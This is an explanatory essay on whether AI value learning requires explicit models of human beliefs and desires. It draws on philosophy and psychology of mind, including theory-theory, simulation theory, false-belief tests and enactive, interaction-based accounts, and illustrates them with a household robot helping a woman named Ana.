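# Does value learning require AI to represent human mental states explicitly?

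## What would it mean to represent a mental state explicitly?

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine learn what people want or value from evidence such as their choices, actions, corrections and words. It is part of AI alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of the work treats people as agents with beliefs and desires and has the machine infer these from behaviour. Psychologists call the human ability to attribute mental states to others theory of mind, or mindreading. A rival tradition in philosophy and psychology holds that people understand one another mainly by doing things together, and only occasionally by inferring hidden mental states. If that is right, a machine might learn to serve people without modelling their minds.

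For example, a household robot might see a woman, Ana, reach for an empty coffee jar on a high shelf. The robot could hand her the jar, tell her it is empty, or fetch the new packet from the cellar. Which of these would help depends on things its camera does not show.

The robot might learn a reward function or a policy from watching Ana. A reward function scores states or outcomes to represent what an agent wants. It might give a high score to a cup of coffee on the table and subtract a little for every minute spent. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as a 90% chance that Ana reaches for the jar when she is in the kitchen at seven. If someone moves the coffee to another cupboard, the old policy has no entry for the new arrangement, but the reward function still gives coffee a high score and, combined with some assumption about how Ana chooses, can predict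 what she will do. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that best explains observed behaviour.

Today's language models mostly get their values less directly. Developers ask people or other models which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Many developers also write out principles and have a model judge answers against them. Neither method requires a labelled variable for what a particular person wants or believes. But a person's choice between answers still needs interpreting, just as a reach towards a shelf does. The rater may prefer an answer because it is better or because they are mistaken about the facts.

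### Wanting and believing

If Ana wants coffee and believes that the jar contains some, the robot should tell her the jar is empty or fetch the packet. If she wants coffee but already knows the jar is empty and means to refill it, fetching the packet would help, but telling her would be a nuisance. If she wants a container for leftover soup, the robot should hand the jar down to her. If she wants a container but thinks this jar is full, she will not reach for it, and the robot can help by telling her it is empty while she searches the other shelves.

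A robot that represents only desires still has to assume something about Ana's beliefs, and the easiest assumption is that she sees the kitchen as it is. When she reaches for an empty coffee jar that she believes is full, the robot infers that she wants an empty jar, hands it to her and records a preference she does not have. A robot that represents only beliefs can't explain her reach either. It may represent that she thinks the jar is full, but not whether she wants to drink the coffee, hide it from her flatmate or read the label.

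Children seem to meet the two demands at different ages. According to *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning*, a review spanning psychology, neuroscience and AI, they begin to understand desire and intention at 14 to 18 months, and false belief at three to four years. The later date is open to dispute, since the review also cites an experiment in which 25-month-olds correctly anticipated what an actor with a false belief would do.

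The robot could ask Ana what she wants. Words are excellent evidence, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that language pushes people to state desires more exactly than they hold them. In his example, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Similarly, once Ana has said "the dark roast", she has an interest in getting the dark roast that she may not have had a moment earlier.

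### Three robots that say the right thing

Imagine three robots, each of which correctly tells Ana that the jar is empty.

One robot has a built-in representation: a variable its designers wrote for what Ana believes about the jar. The program sets it to "full" when she sees the jar full, leaves it unchanged when her flatmate finishes the coffee without her seeing, and uses it to choose what to do. Another has a learned representation. Training on thousands of kitchen scenes left a pattern of internal activity that differs according to what the person has seen, and the robot's choice between speaking and handing something over depends on that pattern. The last robot has neither kind of representation and only announces that a container is empty when someone reaches for it, though visitors will still say that it "realised she thought there was coffee left".

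Dennett gave the classic account of such remarks. To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world, and predict that it will pursue those desires in light of those beliefs. The robot can take this stance towards Ana. It would then assume that she believes the relevant truths her experience has made available, and attribute a false belief to her only where some history explains the error, as when she saw the jar on Monday and her flatmate emptied it on Tuesday. Visitors can take the same stance towards the robot.

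For Dennett, to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in volume. Anyone may adopt the stance, but how well it then predicts is an objective matter. The obvious worry is that one can adopt it towards anything, even a lectern, which one might credit with a firm desire to stay where it is. Dennett, who gave this example himself, replied that attributing the desire gives us no prediction that we did not already have.

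By that measure the rule-following robot does badly. A visitor who takes the remark seriously will expect the robot to keep quiet when Ana has just emptied the jar herself, but it will speak anyway. Dennett also thought that a system with so little inside it could not pass a broad test. He imagined a thermostat that gains the ability to see shivering occupants, the ability to hear, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition gives its inner states more to do and narrows what those states could be about. So although the stance tests behaviour, a demanding enough version also constrains a system's internal workings.

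Describing a program as having a belief does not show what machinery produces its behavior. The philosopher Robert Cummins made this point against Dennett in *Inexplicit Information* (1986), using Dennett's own story of a chess designer who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early", though nothing in the program had that content. Cummins distinguished representing a rule from executing it. A program that merely executes an instruction to bring out the queen has no belief that it should, because it cannot use that content as a premise in reasoning or assess it against evidence.

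Some of the information may be outside the system. Cummins's directions to his house, which count turnings and end opposite a certain parked car, work only in the right town and while the car is still parked there. The rule-following robot has the same weakness. It succeeds because people in Ana's household who reach for jars mostly want what is in them, and nothing in the robot records this.

### When a state counts as explicit

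In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh asks how information a system already has differs from information it still has to work out. Someone who has only the expression "cube root of 125", for example, must compute it before they can use the answer, 5. For Kirsh, explicitness has more to do with process than with structure. It depends on how quickly a system can access the information and use it.

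In *Mental Explicitness* (2005), the philosopher Pierre Steiner lists Kirsh's conditions for explicit representation. The system must be able to separate one symbol from another easily, and to tell trivially which symbol it has and what it means. It must also be able to read the symbol in constant time, meaning within a fixed number of steps however much else it has stored. What the symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes it sets off, also in constant time.

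Suppose the robot keeps a month of video. The recording shows that Ana last saw the jar on Monday, when it was three-quarters full, and that she was out when her flatmate finished the coffee. In a sense, the recording contains her belief that there is still coffee in the jar, but the robot would have to search the video and reason about who could see what to find it. If the robot also kept a note reading "Ana: jar has coffee", it could read the belief directly.

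Taken strictly, Kirsh's test excludes too much. Longer sentences take longer to read, so hardly any English sentence would count as explicit. Steiner objected instead that accounts like Kirsh's confuse whether information is present with whether the system can access it. A state that guides behaviour but is inaccessible to the rest of the system would fail the test, while knowledge stored in a network's connections that the system could retrieve but has not might pass. He proposed requiring a distinct physical structure whose function, when it occurs, is to carry one particular content. A neural network can have such a structure, because the structure may be spread over many units and share some of them with others. Access still seems more important for helping Ana, since a belief the robot cannot consult in time is of no use to her. But Steiner's objection does show that speed of access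 cannot be the whole test.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) draws finer distinctions for trained networks. An internal state may carry information about something, meaning only that the state varies with it. The information may be useful for the system's goals. It may be in a usable format, which researchers often check by testing whether a weighted sum of the units' activity recovers it. And the system may actually use it, so that the state has a causal effect on what happens next. If carrying information were enough, a heart rate would represent excitement, and the month of video would represent Ana's belief. Successful decoding is not enough to show use either, because a network can hold information in a readable format and never use it.

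To show that a robot has learned to represent Ana's belief, researchers must be able to decode that belief from the robot's internal state when Ana is wrong, because when she is right the decoder might be picking up what is in the jar. Changing the internal state while leaving the kitchen alone must also change the robot's behaviour as a change in Ana's belief would, for instance from announcing to handing over. It also helps if the robot uses the same state for other tasks, such as predicting where Ana will look for coffee tomorrow, since otherwise it is hard to tell a representation of belief from a trigger for one response. A built-in variable must also be shown to affect the robot's behaviour, because programs contain plenty of variables that affect nothing.

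The word "explicit" doesn't fit these cases well. Baker and colleagues note that neuroscientists often call information explicit if one plausible further step of processing can read it out. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) uses the word only for knowledge in a medium separable from the agent, which others can read, cite and revise directly, and calls anything that exists only in a model's parameters or activations implicit. The same pattern of activity can therefore be explicit in the first sense and implicit in the second. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) follows the philosopher Martin Davies in placing tacit knowledge between rules that an observer could read off the source code and mere conformity to rules. Learned representations fall in between, and so does any interesting version of the question, because if "explicitly" means legible in the code, a single trained network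 that reliably helps Ana is enough to show that the answer is no, and if it means only carrying some information, the answer is yes, but nearly trivial.

### Four claims in one

The claim that value learning needs models of mental states may mean that value learning is impossible without them. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning* calls the ability to infer human mental states a prerequisite for integrating AI into society. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) call inferring beliefs, goals and desires a necessary step for any agent that is to assist or cooperate with people.

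Taken literally, this claim is false for a fixed, finite set of situations, because a table listing the best response to every possible history of events in the kitchen would match the behaviour of the best mindreader. The table must still include the history, though. Suppose two scenes look identical, but in one Ana emptied the jar herself and in the other her flatmate emptied it while she was out. If the right responses differ, a robot that responds only to the present scene must get one of them wrong. Something in a successful system therefore has to vary with what Ana has seen. That makes it information in a minimal sense, which is much less than a representation of her belief.

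The table is also enormous, which leads to a more modest claim, that modeling mental states reduces the data needed. Thirty events that each may or may not have happened allow more than a billion histories, but a variable for whether Ana thinks there is coffee sorts them into two groups.

Ho and Griffiths report results on how well models predict choices between gambles. In a 2015 competition, with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. In a later competition, with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning came out ahead. Peterson and colleagues then analysed choices on more than 10,000 pairs and found that a neural network free of psychological assumptions outdid every existing theory. A mixture of the classic theories did equally well, though, and reached a high level of performance far faster. Psychological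 assumptions therefore help a model learn from less data, but this advantage shrinks as data accumulate. It is less clear how far the advantage extends to beliefs, because the theories describe how people weigh gains and probabilities, not what someone mistakenly thinks is in a jar.

Reliable generalisation is a separate matter, since a system with ample data about one kitchen may still fail in another. Ho and Griffiths warn that machine learning systems trained in one domain can have difficulty in a related one, and they think that transfer requires the causal principles underlying people's decisions. Expected utility theory, on which people choose whatever has the highest value on average, illustrates why such principles could help. Given how much a person values each outcome, it predicts their choices in situations where nobody has observed them. But it assumes that people are rational,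 and psychologists have been documenting since the 1970s that they are not. A wrong theory of the mind also generalises, so its errors carry over to new situations. Testing the claim therefore requires experiments that change the situation after training and compare systems that model mental states with systems that do not.

Finally, such models might help people inspect the system. If the robot keeps a readable record of what Ana wants, she can find and delete a false entry, such as one saying that she likes empty jars. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* values explicit knowledge partly for this reason, but treats implicit knowledge as indispensable for perception and fluent language.

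Builders may be able to get some of both readability and performance. Ho and Griffiths describe work in which Agrawal and colleagues took more than 10 million human decisions about what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable collision. They used an opaque model of those decisions to find flaws in a readable one, which they revised until it performed about as well. But readability is of little use if the robot's actions depend on something else, because Ana could correct the entry and still receive empty jars.

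## How do theory-of-mind accounts explain social understanding?

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) described the attribution of mental states to oneself and others as a theory because nobody can observe these states directly, and because inferences about them can help predict behaviour.

Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched short videos of a person in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach, for example because they hung from the ceiling. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials.

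Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah took the person to want the bananas and to know how to get them. But she might only have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or picking what she would do in the cage herself. To test the second possibility, they made videos of a trainer she liked and an acquaintance she did not, and added photographs of mishaps such as falling over the box. Sarah chose the solution on all eight trials with the trainer but on only two of eight with the acquaintance, so she was not simply choosing what she would do. She may still have been choosing what she would like to see happen, which requires no thought about what either person knew. Another experiment tested whether she would expect a child to know less than an adult, but it was inconclusive because young children can do all the tasks it used.

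Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs. Whether an animal or a robot has a theory of mind may therefore depend on which mental states the question is about.

The term "theory of mind" also seems to imply that people understand others by using a theory. *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research* (Overgaard and Michael, 2015) explains that most researchers now prefer "mindreading" because it leaves open whether people use one.

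### Knowing about minds

Overgaard and Michael compare the main accounts using a simple example. Ben hears that his acquaintance Mia has just suffered an injustice, then runs into her and sees her flushed face and frown. Each account must explain how Ben concludes that Mia is angry.

According to theory-theory, Ben has general knowledge about people, including that people who suffer an injustice tend to be angry and that people who frown tend to be angry. He combines this knowledge with what he has heard and seen, and infers that Mia is angry.

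To predict what Mia will do, Ben needs more of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives one candidate law: if someone wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, they will decide to do it. If Mia wants an apology and believes her manager would give her one if she asked, Ben can expect her to go to the manager's office and ask.

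According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), the standard view of mindreading is that understanding another person requires representing their attitudes (that they want or believe something), the contents of those attitudes (what they want or believe), and how the attitudes affect one another. Theory-theory adds that people do this using general principles about minds.

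Lavelle (2012), in *Theory-Theory and the Direct Perception of Mental States*, points out that theory-theory describes processes people are not aware of. So theory-theory could be true even if Ben just sees that Mia is angry, because an unconscious inference could be what allows him to see it. This also means that nobody can confirm theory-theory by observing their own thinking.

Theory-theorists disagree about where the knowledge comes from. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think that children build it much as scientists build theories, by making predictions and revising their ideas when the predictions fail. A child might at first think of beliefs as copies of the world, then find that this can't explain why her brother looks for his shoes where they no longer are. The psychologists Alan Leslie and Simon Baron-Cohen instead proposed a module, a specialised mechanism that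 has the basic concepts built in and starts working at some point in development.

Leslie rejects the label "theory-theorist", though surveys often apply it to him. In *How to acquire a 'representational theory of mind'*, Leslie (2000) argued that Gopnik and Wellman's criteria for a theory are too weak. A child's knowledge of English meets them, since it is abstract and coherent and covers sentences she has never heard, but she does not know any linguistics. He also denied that modules are fixed at birth. The mental dictionary, which many modularists consider a module, starts empty and grows to tens of thousands of words.

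For a machine, this resembles the choice between built-in and learned representations of belief and desire. Either way, the finished system represents both.

### Using one's own mind

Simulation theorists think that Ben can do without most of this knowledge because he can use his own mind to find out what makes people angry. He imagines being treated as Mia was, or making a face like hers. His mind responds with something like anger, and he attributes anger to her.

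He can predict her next move in the same way. He imagines wanting an apology and believing that the manager would give one, then uses his own decision-making to work out what he would do with that desire and belief. He decides that he would go to the manager's office, so he expects Mia to go there. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave. An engineer can calculate its behaviour from aerodynamics, or build a model of the plane and test it.

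Gallagher (2007), in *Logical and phenomenological arguments against simulation theory*, noted that simulation theorists do not all mean the same thing by simulation, and argued against all of their versions. Alvin Goldman's version has three stages. Ben first simulates the anger, then looks inward and classifies it as anger, and finally judges that Mia is angry. Goldman's account therefore doesn't need the general laws, but Ben still needs the concept of anger and still attributes anger to Mia.

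Another philosopher, Jane Heal, limits simulation to cases where one mental state makes sense in light of another. If Mia wants sushi and believes that she can order it by phone, Ben can work out what she will do by imagining that he has the same desire and belief. But if her face is flushed because of a drug, he needs to know what the drug does, because imagination will not help him.

Dennett objected that simulation is really a kind of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on his knowledge of physics, and he saw no reason why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that people are much more like one another than like bridges, so Ben can run the process that Mia's mind runs without knowing how it works. The philosopher Frank Jackson answered that Ben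 must then at least assume that he and Mia are alike, and that this assumption is itself a piece of theory. But simulation can work as long as they are in fact alike, whether or not Ben assumes it.

That reply seems right, but it means that simulation is only as accurate as the simulator is similar to the person. If a robot predicts what Ana will do by running its own planner, its predictions will be wrong wherever the planner differs from her. For instance, the planner may always choose the shortest route to the cupboard, while Ana goes round by the window to look at the weather.

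People also make mistakes of this kind. They tend to assume that others know what they know, as we would expect if they start from their own minds and adjust too little. But theory-theorists could also explain this if people's theory of mind includes a default assumption that others share their knowledge.

Huntington's disease, which can damage the brain mechanism for disgust, provides more telling evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on simulation describes Luca Barlassina's work on patients who have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, although they still know what disgust is and what causes it. If this general knowledge were enough to recognise disgust in faces, they should do better. But they can still recognise disgust from other visual cues, so Barlassina concluded that people use both simulation and theory. Most researchers now agree with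 him, but they have not settled how much mindreading relies on each.

### Why false belief became the test

A child's behaviour usually does not reveal whether the child represents other people's beliefs, because people's beliefs about everyday things are mostly true. If Sally saw someone put a marble in a box, a child can correctly predict that she will look in the box by thinking either about what Sally believes or only about where the marble is.

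In the standard test, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The child will say the basket if they go by Sally's belief, or the box if they go by where the marble actually is. Leslie describes two control questions to check that the child remembers where Sally put the marble and knows where it is now. Without them, a child who had missed the move might say "the basket" only because they thought the marble was still there.

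Researchers have to test a robot that may represent Ana's beliefs when she is wrong for the same reason.

Even so, neither result is conclusive. A child who thinks people look for things where they left them will also say "the basket", without representing any belief. To rule this out, the experimenter has to vary the story, for example by having Sally watch through a window as Ann moves the marble. A child following the rule will still say "the basket", even though Sally now believes the marble is in the box.

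Failure on the false belief task is also hard to interpret. Most children pass at about four, and *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (Westra, 2016) describes a long dispute about why younger children fail. Some researchers think they have not yet acquired the concept of belief, while others think they have it but struggle with the test. Bloom and German (2000) argued that the task should not serve as the test of theory of mind, because passing it takes other abilities too, and because a child can understand a good deal about minds without understanding false belief. For example, a child may know what Mia wants and how she feels.

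### Predicting what nobody has seen before

The main argument for these accounts is that beliefs and desires can combine in endless ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes there are none at home but some at the grocery store. Anyone who knows this can explain why he has just left the house, predict where he is going, and meet him there. If he wants batteries instead, or believes the market has the cheapest bananas, they can revise the prediction without watching him shop again.

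Suppose there are ten things Steve might want and ten places where he might think the one he wants is, which makes a hundred combinations. Someone who learned a separate habit for each combination would need a hundred habits, but a single rule covers them all: Steve goes where he thinks the thing he wants is. The same rule still works if an eleventh place is added.

Premack and Woodruff compared this to grammar. People can understand sentences they have never heard, which they could hardly do if they had only memorised old ones. Similarly, Premack and Woodruff thought, familiar associations may be enough in familiar situations, but predictions about new situations come from a theory. They admitted that their case was weaker than the one for language, because linguists can say exactly how a new sentence differs in structure from the old ones, but nobody can do this for most problems that people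 and chimpanzees solve. Their chimpanzee Sarah might therefore have been generalising from similar cases.

The rule is also less useful for prediction than it seems, because it holds only when other things are equal. If Little Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, one can predict that he will be happy if he finds one today. But most people can also think of situations in which finding a dollar would make him miserable, and nobody has a list of them. The philosopher Robert Gordon gives the example of a runner who comes to a puddle on the track. He says that he knows of no rule that predicts whether the runner will go around it. Instead, he imagines wanting both to win and to stay dry, and his answer depends on whether this is the race or only a practice run.

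The argument is still good, but its conclusion is fairly modest. To predict what people will do in many new situations, it helps greatly to keep what they want separate from what they believe, and to have a way to combine the two. The method of combining them might be a stored law, as theory-theorists think, or a decision-making process that runs on other people's beliefs and desires. Bayesian models of mindreading, which calculate how probable each combination of belief and desire is given what someone does, have the same structure.

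### Simulation without the concept of belief

Gordon's version of simulation needs the fewest mental-state concepts. On his view, Ben imagines being Mia, as an actor does with a character, so that "I" refers to her. He does not imagine how he would feel in her place and then attribute that feeling to her. While imagining being Mia, he responds to the decision itself, which is outrageous. Gordon thinks Ben already represents Mia's state of mind in this way, although he has not looked inward or formed the judgement "Mia is angry".

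Critics reply that feeling something like anger is not the same as taking another person to be angry. They are right that something must link the feeling to Mia, or Ben would just be in a bad mood himself. But the link might only be that Ben uses the feeling to predict Mia's behaviour rather than his own, which would not require a concept of anger.

Gordon, in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, argues that people usually explain actions by citing facts rather than beliefs. Asked why a man stepped off the path, they say "because there was a puddle". They say "because he thought there was a puddle" only if they suspect that there wasn't one. In his view, this is because the brain uses the same set of facts to plan its own actions and to interpret other people's, and changes that set only when it has to. This saves effort, much as video compression saves space by storing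 only what differs from one frame to the next.

The linguistic evidence is weaker than Gordon suggests. People often leave out what is obvious, so their not mentioning a belief hardly shows that their brains do not represent it. The point about economy is more persuasive. If Ben and Mia can both see the puddle, a second record of Mia's belief that it is there adds nothing to Ben's predictions.

In Gordon's simulation account, we predict what a mistaken person will do by ignoring the fact that person doesn't know and working out what we would do ourselves. To predict where Sally will look for her marble, we ignore that Ann moved it, so we choose the basket. A system could pass the false-belief test this way without any concept of belief.

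A robot that works like this would represent beliefs such as Sally's, even though it has no variable called "belief" and no general laws about believers. Suppose it is in a kitchen where Ana thinks there is coffee in the jar and her flatmate knows there is none. The robot has to leave out the fact that the jar is empty when it plans as Ana and put it back when it plans as the flatmate. It therefore needs a record of which facts to leave out for whom, though not when everyone is right. That record meets the tests for a learned representation, because it changes with what each person believes and the robot's predictions depend on it.

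Theory-of-mind accounts differ on what kind of representation social understanding requires. Theory-theorists hold that people need general principles about mental states, Goldman that they need concepts of mental states, and Gordon that they mostly need a picture of the world that they can adjust for different people.

Gordon's shortcut works less well for desires when a robot uses it. He thinks people can start from their own desires because, for most of human history, they lived in small groups whose members found much the same things frightening or attractive. A robot can start from its own picture of Ana's kitchen, but it could project onto her only the goals its designers gave it, and she will share few of them.

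## What do enactive and interactionist accounts say instead?

Theory-theorists and simulation theorists agree that something must happen in Ben's mind between seeing Mia's frown and taking her to be angry, and disagree only about what it is. Interactionists, who belong to the rival tradition that gives priority to shared activity, object to this shared assumption.

Overgaard and Michael trace this family of views to a 2001 proposal by Shaun Gallagher. Its proponents deny different claims. Gallagher denies that other minds are hidden, so he also denies that we usually have to infer what is in them. The philosopher Daniel Hutto accepts that people explain actions by beliefs and desires, but denies that they learn to do so by acquiring a theory. Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo deny that social understanding takes place only inside individuals. They work within the enactive approach, which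 treats cognition as a living agent making sense of its world and does not explain it by internal representations.

Even if Gallagher is right about people, the robot might still need an internal state that tracks whether Ana is annoyed, and seeing her annoyance would just be a way of setting that state. Only the enactive approach suggests that people might understand each other without any such state for the robot to copy.

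### Seeing that someone is angry

Direct perception is the part of Gallagher's interaction theory that competes most directly with theory and simulation. When you look at your red car, he says, you see your car, without first seeing an unidentified red shape and working out what it is. In the same way, Ben sees the anger in Mia's frown without needing to infer it or imagine being her. Gallagher thinks we can usually perceive enough to understand other people, and that we theorise or simulate only in the rare cases where we can't.

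This is a good description of what it is like to see an angry face, but it works less well for beliefs. Overgaard and Michael borrow the example of someone who believes that Noah wasn't the only person who could have survived the flood. Nobody could see that belief in the person's face. Ana's belief about the coffee jar is simpler but no easier to see, because she would reach for the jar in much the same way if she wanted a container for soup.

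Overgaard and Michael mainly object that the older theories never had to deny direct perception. Heal wrote that nothing in her view ruled it out, and Gordon saw no conflict with his. Peter Carruthers, a theory-theorist, says that we often see a person as pleased at a compliment. Overgaard and Michael follow the philosopher Gregory Currie in treating theory-theory and simulation theory as research programmes, meaning broad proposals about what kind of process produces social understanding. The process need not be conscious, as Lavelle noted of theory-theory, so either kind could let Ben see the anger. Even seeing a car as yours needs some such explanation, since a stranger would see only a red car.

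Gallagher's supporters could reply that theorising is something people do, and that it is a mistake to attribute it to brain processes. But Overgaard and Michael only need the claim that some unconscious processes use a lot of stored information about minds and others use little, which seems hard to deny. This is the form of the dispute that matters for machines. If a camera system labels a face "angry", calling the result perception doesn't explain how the system got from the pixels to the label.

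Gallagher also complains that the older theories treat people as spectators, although we normally deal with one another face to face. Overgaard and Michael consider this a straw man. Even the theory-theorist Gopnik thinks toddlers may learn about other people's desires largely through emotionally charged interactions. People also like to watch others, as the existence of reality television shows. The complaint is fairer as a criticism of the experiments. Children in false-belief studies often watched a story from the outside. Mainstream researchers accept that this was artificial and have therefore involved children more in later studies.

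### Learning from stories

According to Hutto's narrative practice hypothesis, children learn to explain actions in terms of beliefs and desires by hearing stories and discussing what the characters know, feel and want. A father reading *Little Red Riding Hood* might ask his daughter who the girl thinks is in the bed. After many conversations like this, the daughter can understand that people act for reasons. Hutto regards this as a practical skill and denies that she has stored principles about minds or learned to simulate them.

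Hutto agrees with theory-theorists that people attribute beliefs and desires, but disagrees about how people acquire this ability and what they learn in acquiring it.

Overgaard and Michael doubt that stories could teach this skill without also teaching general principles, because real situations never match a story exactly. A girl who had only memorised *Little Red Riding Hood* could not use it to understand why her brother is looking for his shoes in the wrong cupboard. She would need to have learned something more general, such as that people act on what they think is true. Hutto himself says that stories show how attitudes such as belief and desire fit together. This sounds like the knowledge that theory-theorists have in mind, so Overgaard and Michael think Hutto's account is in danger of becoming a version of theory-theory.

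Their argument is strong, but people also generalise skills that they could not state as principles. Someone who can ride one bicycle can usually ride another, and few cyclists could explain how they balance. So Hutto could insist that the girl has no theory, but something in her must still respond to what her brother believes, distinguish it from what he wants, and affect what she expects him to do. That is enough to count as a learned representation of belief. If Hutto is right, a machine might not need laws of psychology, but it would still need to represent mental states in some form.

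### Making sense together

The enactive approach begins with living things. An organism has to keep itself alive and can fail, so some things around it, such as food, matter to it. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for how an organism deals with its surroundings in light of what matters to it. By this standard, De Jaegher and Froese (2009), in *On the Role of Social Interaction in Individual Agency*, do not count any existing robot as an agent, because robots follow norms that others impose on them and produce none of their own.

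In *Participatory sense-making* (2007), De Jaegher and Di Paolo extended this idea to social life. In their favourite example, two people approach each other in a narrow corridor, both step to the same side, and then both step to the other. Each wants only to get past, but each step puts them in each other's way again and prompts another step, so the interaction briefly keeps itself going against the wishes of both. They can end it by stopping, laughing or saying "after you".

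De Jaegher and Di Paolo say that an interaction like this has become autonomous, meaning that its parts sustain one another and form a recognisable whole. De Jaegher and Froese add that only agents can make meaning, and that an interaction has no point of view of its own. But people make sense of the world partly by moving around in it, so when their movements become coordinated, their sense-making can too. In mild cases one person guides another, for example by pointing something out. In the strongest cases they arrive at a meaning that neither could have produced alone.

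De Jaegher and Froese illustrate this with giving. A man holds out an object without having decided whether to hand it over or only show it. His companion takes it, and it becomes a gift. If someone had asked him a moment earlier what he intended, there might have been no answer. Dennett's customer with the baked beans was in a similar position. This is a problem for value learning, which normally assumes that people's wants exist before the machine tries to learn them.

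Researchers have recently begun to study such encounters as they unfold. The Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization's *How coordination emerges during real-time social interaction* (2025) describes work on how far people cooperate or compete when they reach for the same object or meet in a narrow doorway. They settle this by adjusting to each other's timing and other subtle cues from moment to moment, whereas players in classical laboratory games have to choose between fixed options in advance.

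None of this rules out mindreading. Two people in a corridor might each be guessing which way the other intends to go, and guessing wrong. To find out what interaction contributes, researchers need a situation where they can separate it from what each person works out alone.

### Three things interaction might do

Everyone in this debate accepts that interaction matters to social understanding, but they disagree about what role it plays. In *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010) distinguished three possible roles: part of the context, an enabling condition, or a constituent. In a tango, for example, a slippery floor is part of the context because it affects how the dance goes. The dancers' past lessons are an enabling condition because there would be no dance without them. Each partner's steps are constituents because they are part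 of the dance itself.

Interaction is clearly part of the context of much social understanding. Overgaard and Michael cite evidence that people recognise joy and anger more readily when a face is looking at them, but fear and sadness more readily when it is looking away. Interaction is also very likely an enabling condition, since a child who never interacted with anyone would probably not develop normal mindreading. Theory-theorists and simulation theorists accept this. Leslie thinks social interaction triggers and tunes the mindreading module, and Goldman thinks playing together gives children practice in simulating.

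The dispute is therefore about whether interaction is ever a constituent of social understanding. De Jaegher and colleagues define a constituent as a process that helps produce the phenomenon and must be present while it occurs. Ben's childhood doesn't qualify, because it was over long before he met Mia. Interaction also can't be a constituent of all social understanding, since we can see that a character in a film is sad without interacting with her, and most five-year-olds pass the standard false-belief test as onlookers. But De Jaegher and colleagues claim that interaction sometimes complements the mechanisms inside individuals, and can even replace them.

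In *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, Herschbach objects that their scheme does not draw its distinctions clearly. The tango shows why this might be a problem, since a partner's steps look like an enabling condition as well as a constituent: there would be no tango without them. The definition separates enabling conditions from constituents only if we already know where the phenomenon begins and ends, which is what the two sides dispute about social cognition.

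### Finding someone by touch

The main evidence for the constitutive claim comes from an experiment in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (Auvray, Lenay and Stewart, 2009), which tested whether people could still recognise each other with almost no social contact. *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) gives the details.

Two blindfolded people sat in separate rooms, each with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse left or right moved them along an invisible line 600 pixels long, whose ends joined to form a circle. Each person occupied four pixels of the line. Whatever they touched, they felt the same tap on a finger of their free hand.

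Each player could touch the partner, an object that never moved, or a copy that stayed exactly 50 pixels to one side of the partner and so made all the same movements. When a player touched the partner, both felt it, but when a player touched the copy, the partner felt nothing. The experimenters asked players to click whenever they thought they had met their partner, and did not tell them how the copy worked.

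The ten pairs of players could tell moving objects from fixed ones, but they could not tell their partner from the copy. The partner accounted for 66% of clicks, the copy for 23% and the fixed object for 11%, but players had also touched the partner far more often than the copy. Per contact, they were no more likely to click for the partner than for the copy, and if anything slightly less likely.

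The players succeeded because their encounters with each other tended to last longer than their encounters with the copy. Anyone who felt a tap tended to turn back to check what it was. If two players touched, both felt it and turned back, so they crossed again and turned back again. If a player touched the copy, only that player turned back. The partner had felt nothing and carried on searching, and the copy moved away with them.

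This made a crude rule for clicking work well. Lenay and Stewart found that players tended to click after many recent taps from something they could not pin down to one place. That rule cannot distinguish a person from a copy, but 78% of all contacts with moving things were with the partner, so a player who clicked at random on moving things would usually have been right.

De Jaegher and Froese describe a simulation in which Di Paolo and two colleagues evolved simple artificial agents to do the same task. The agents coped with the copy much as people did, but had trouble telling their partner from the fixed object. They came to distinguish the two by apparent size. When two agents cross in opposite directions, each passes the other in about half the time it would take to pass something stationary, so the partner registered as smaller, and the agents stayed with things that registered as small.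 The partner's apparent size depended on the movements of both agents, and their staying together kept it small. These agents had simple sensors and very small neural networks, so it would be far-fetched to say that they were attributing beliefs to each other.

### An aid to judgement or a part of it?

De Jaegher and colleagues took the human experiment as a case in which interaction constitutes social cognition. Overgaard and Michael disagreed, arguing that the experiment was social because players judged when they had met another person. Players made this judgement just as readily when they touched the copy, where there was no real interaction. The players could have been following the rule that anything that moves is the partner. The interaction only gave them more chances to apply the rule when it was correct.

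Interactionists might reply that the interaction explains why players judged correctly, and that this is what needs explaining. Overgaard and Michael answered that something can help people get the right answer without being part of how they think. In their thought experiment, players get an electric shock whenever they stray too far from their partner. The players would then click mostly in the right place, but nobody would say that the machine giving the shocks was part of their social cognition.

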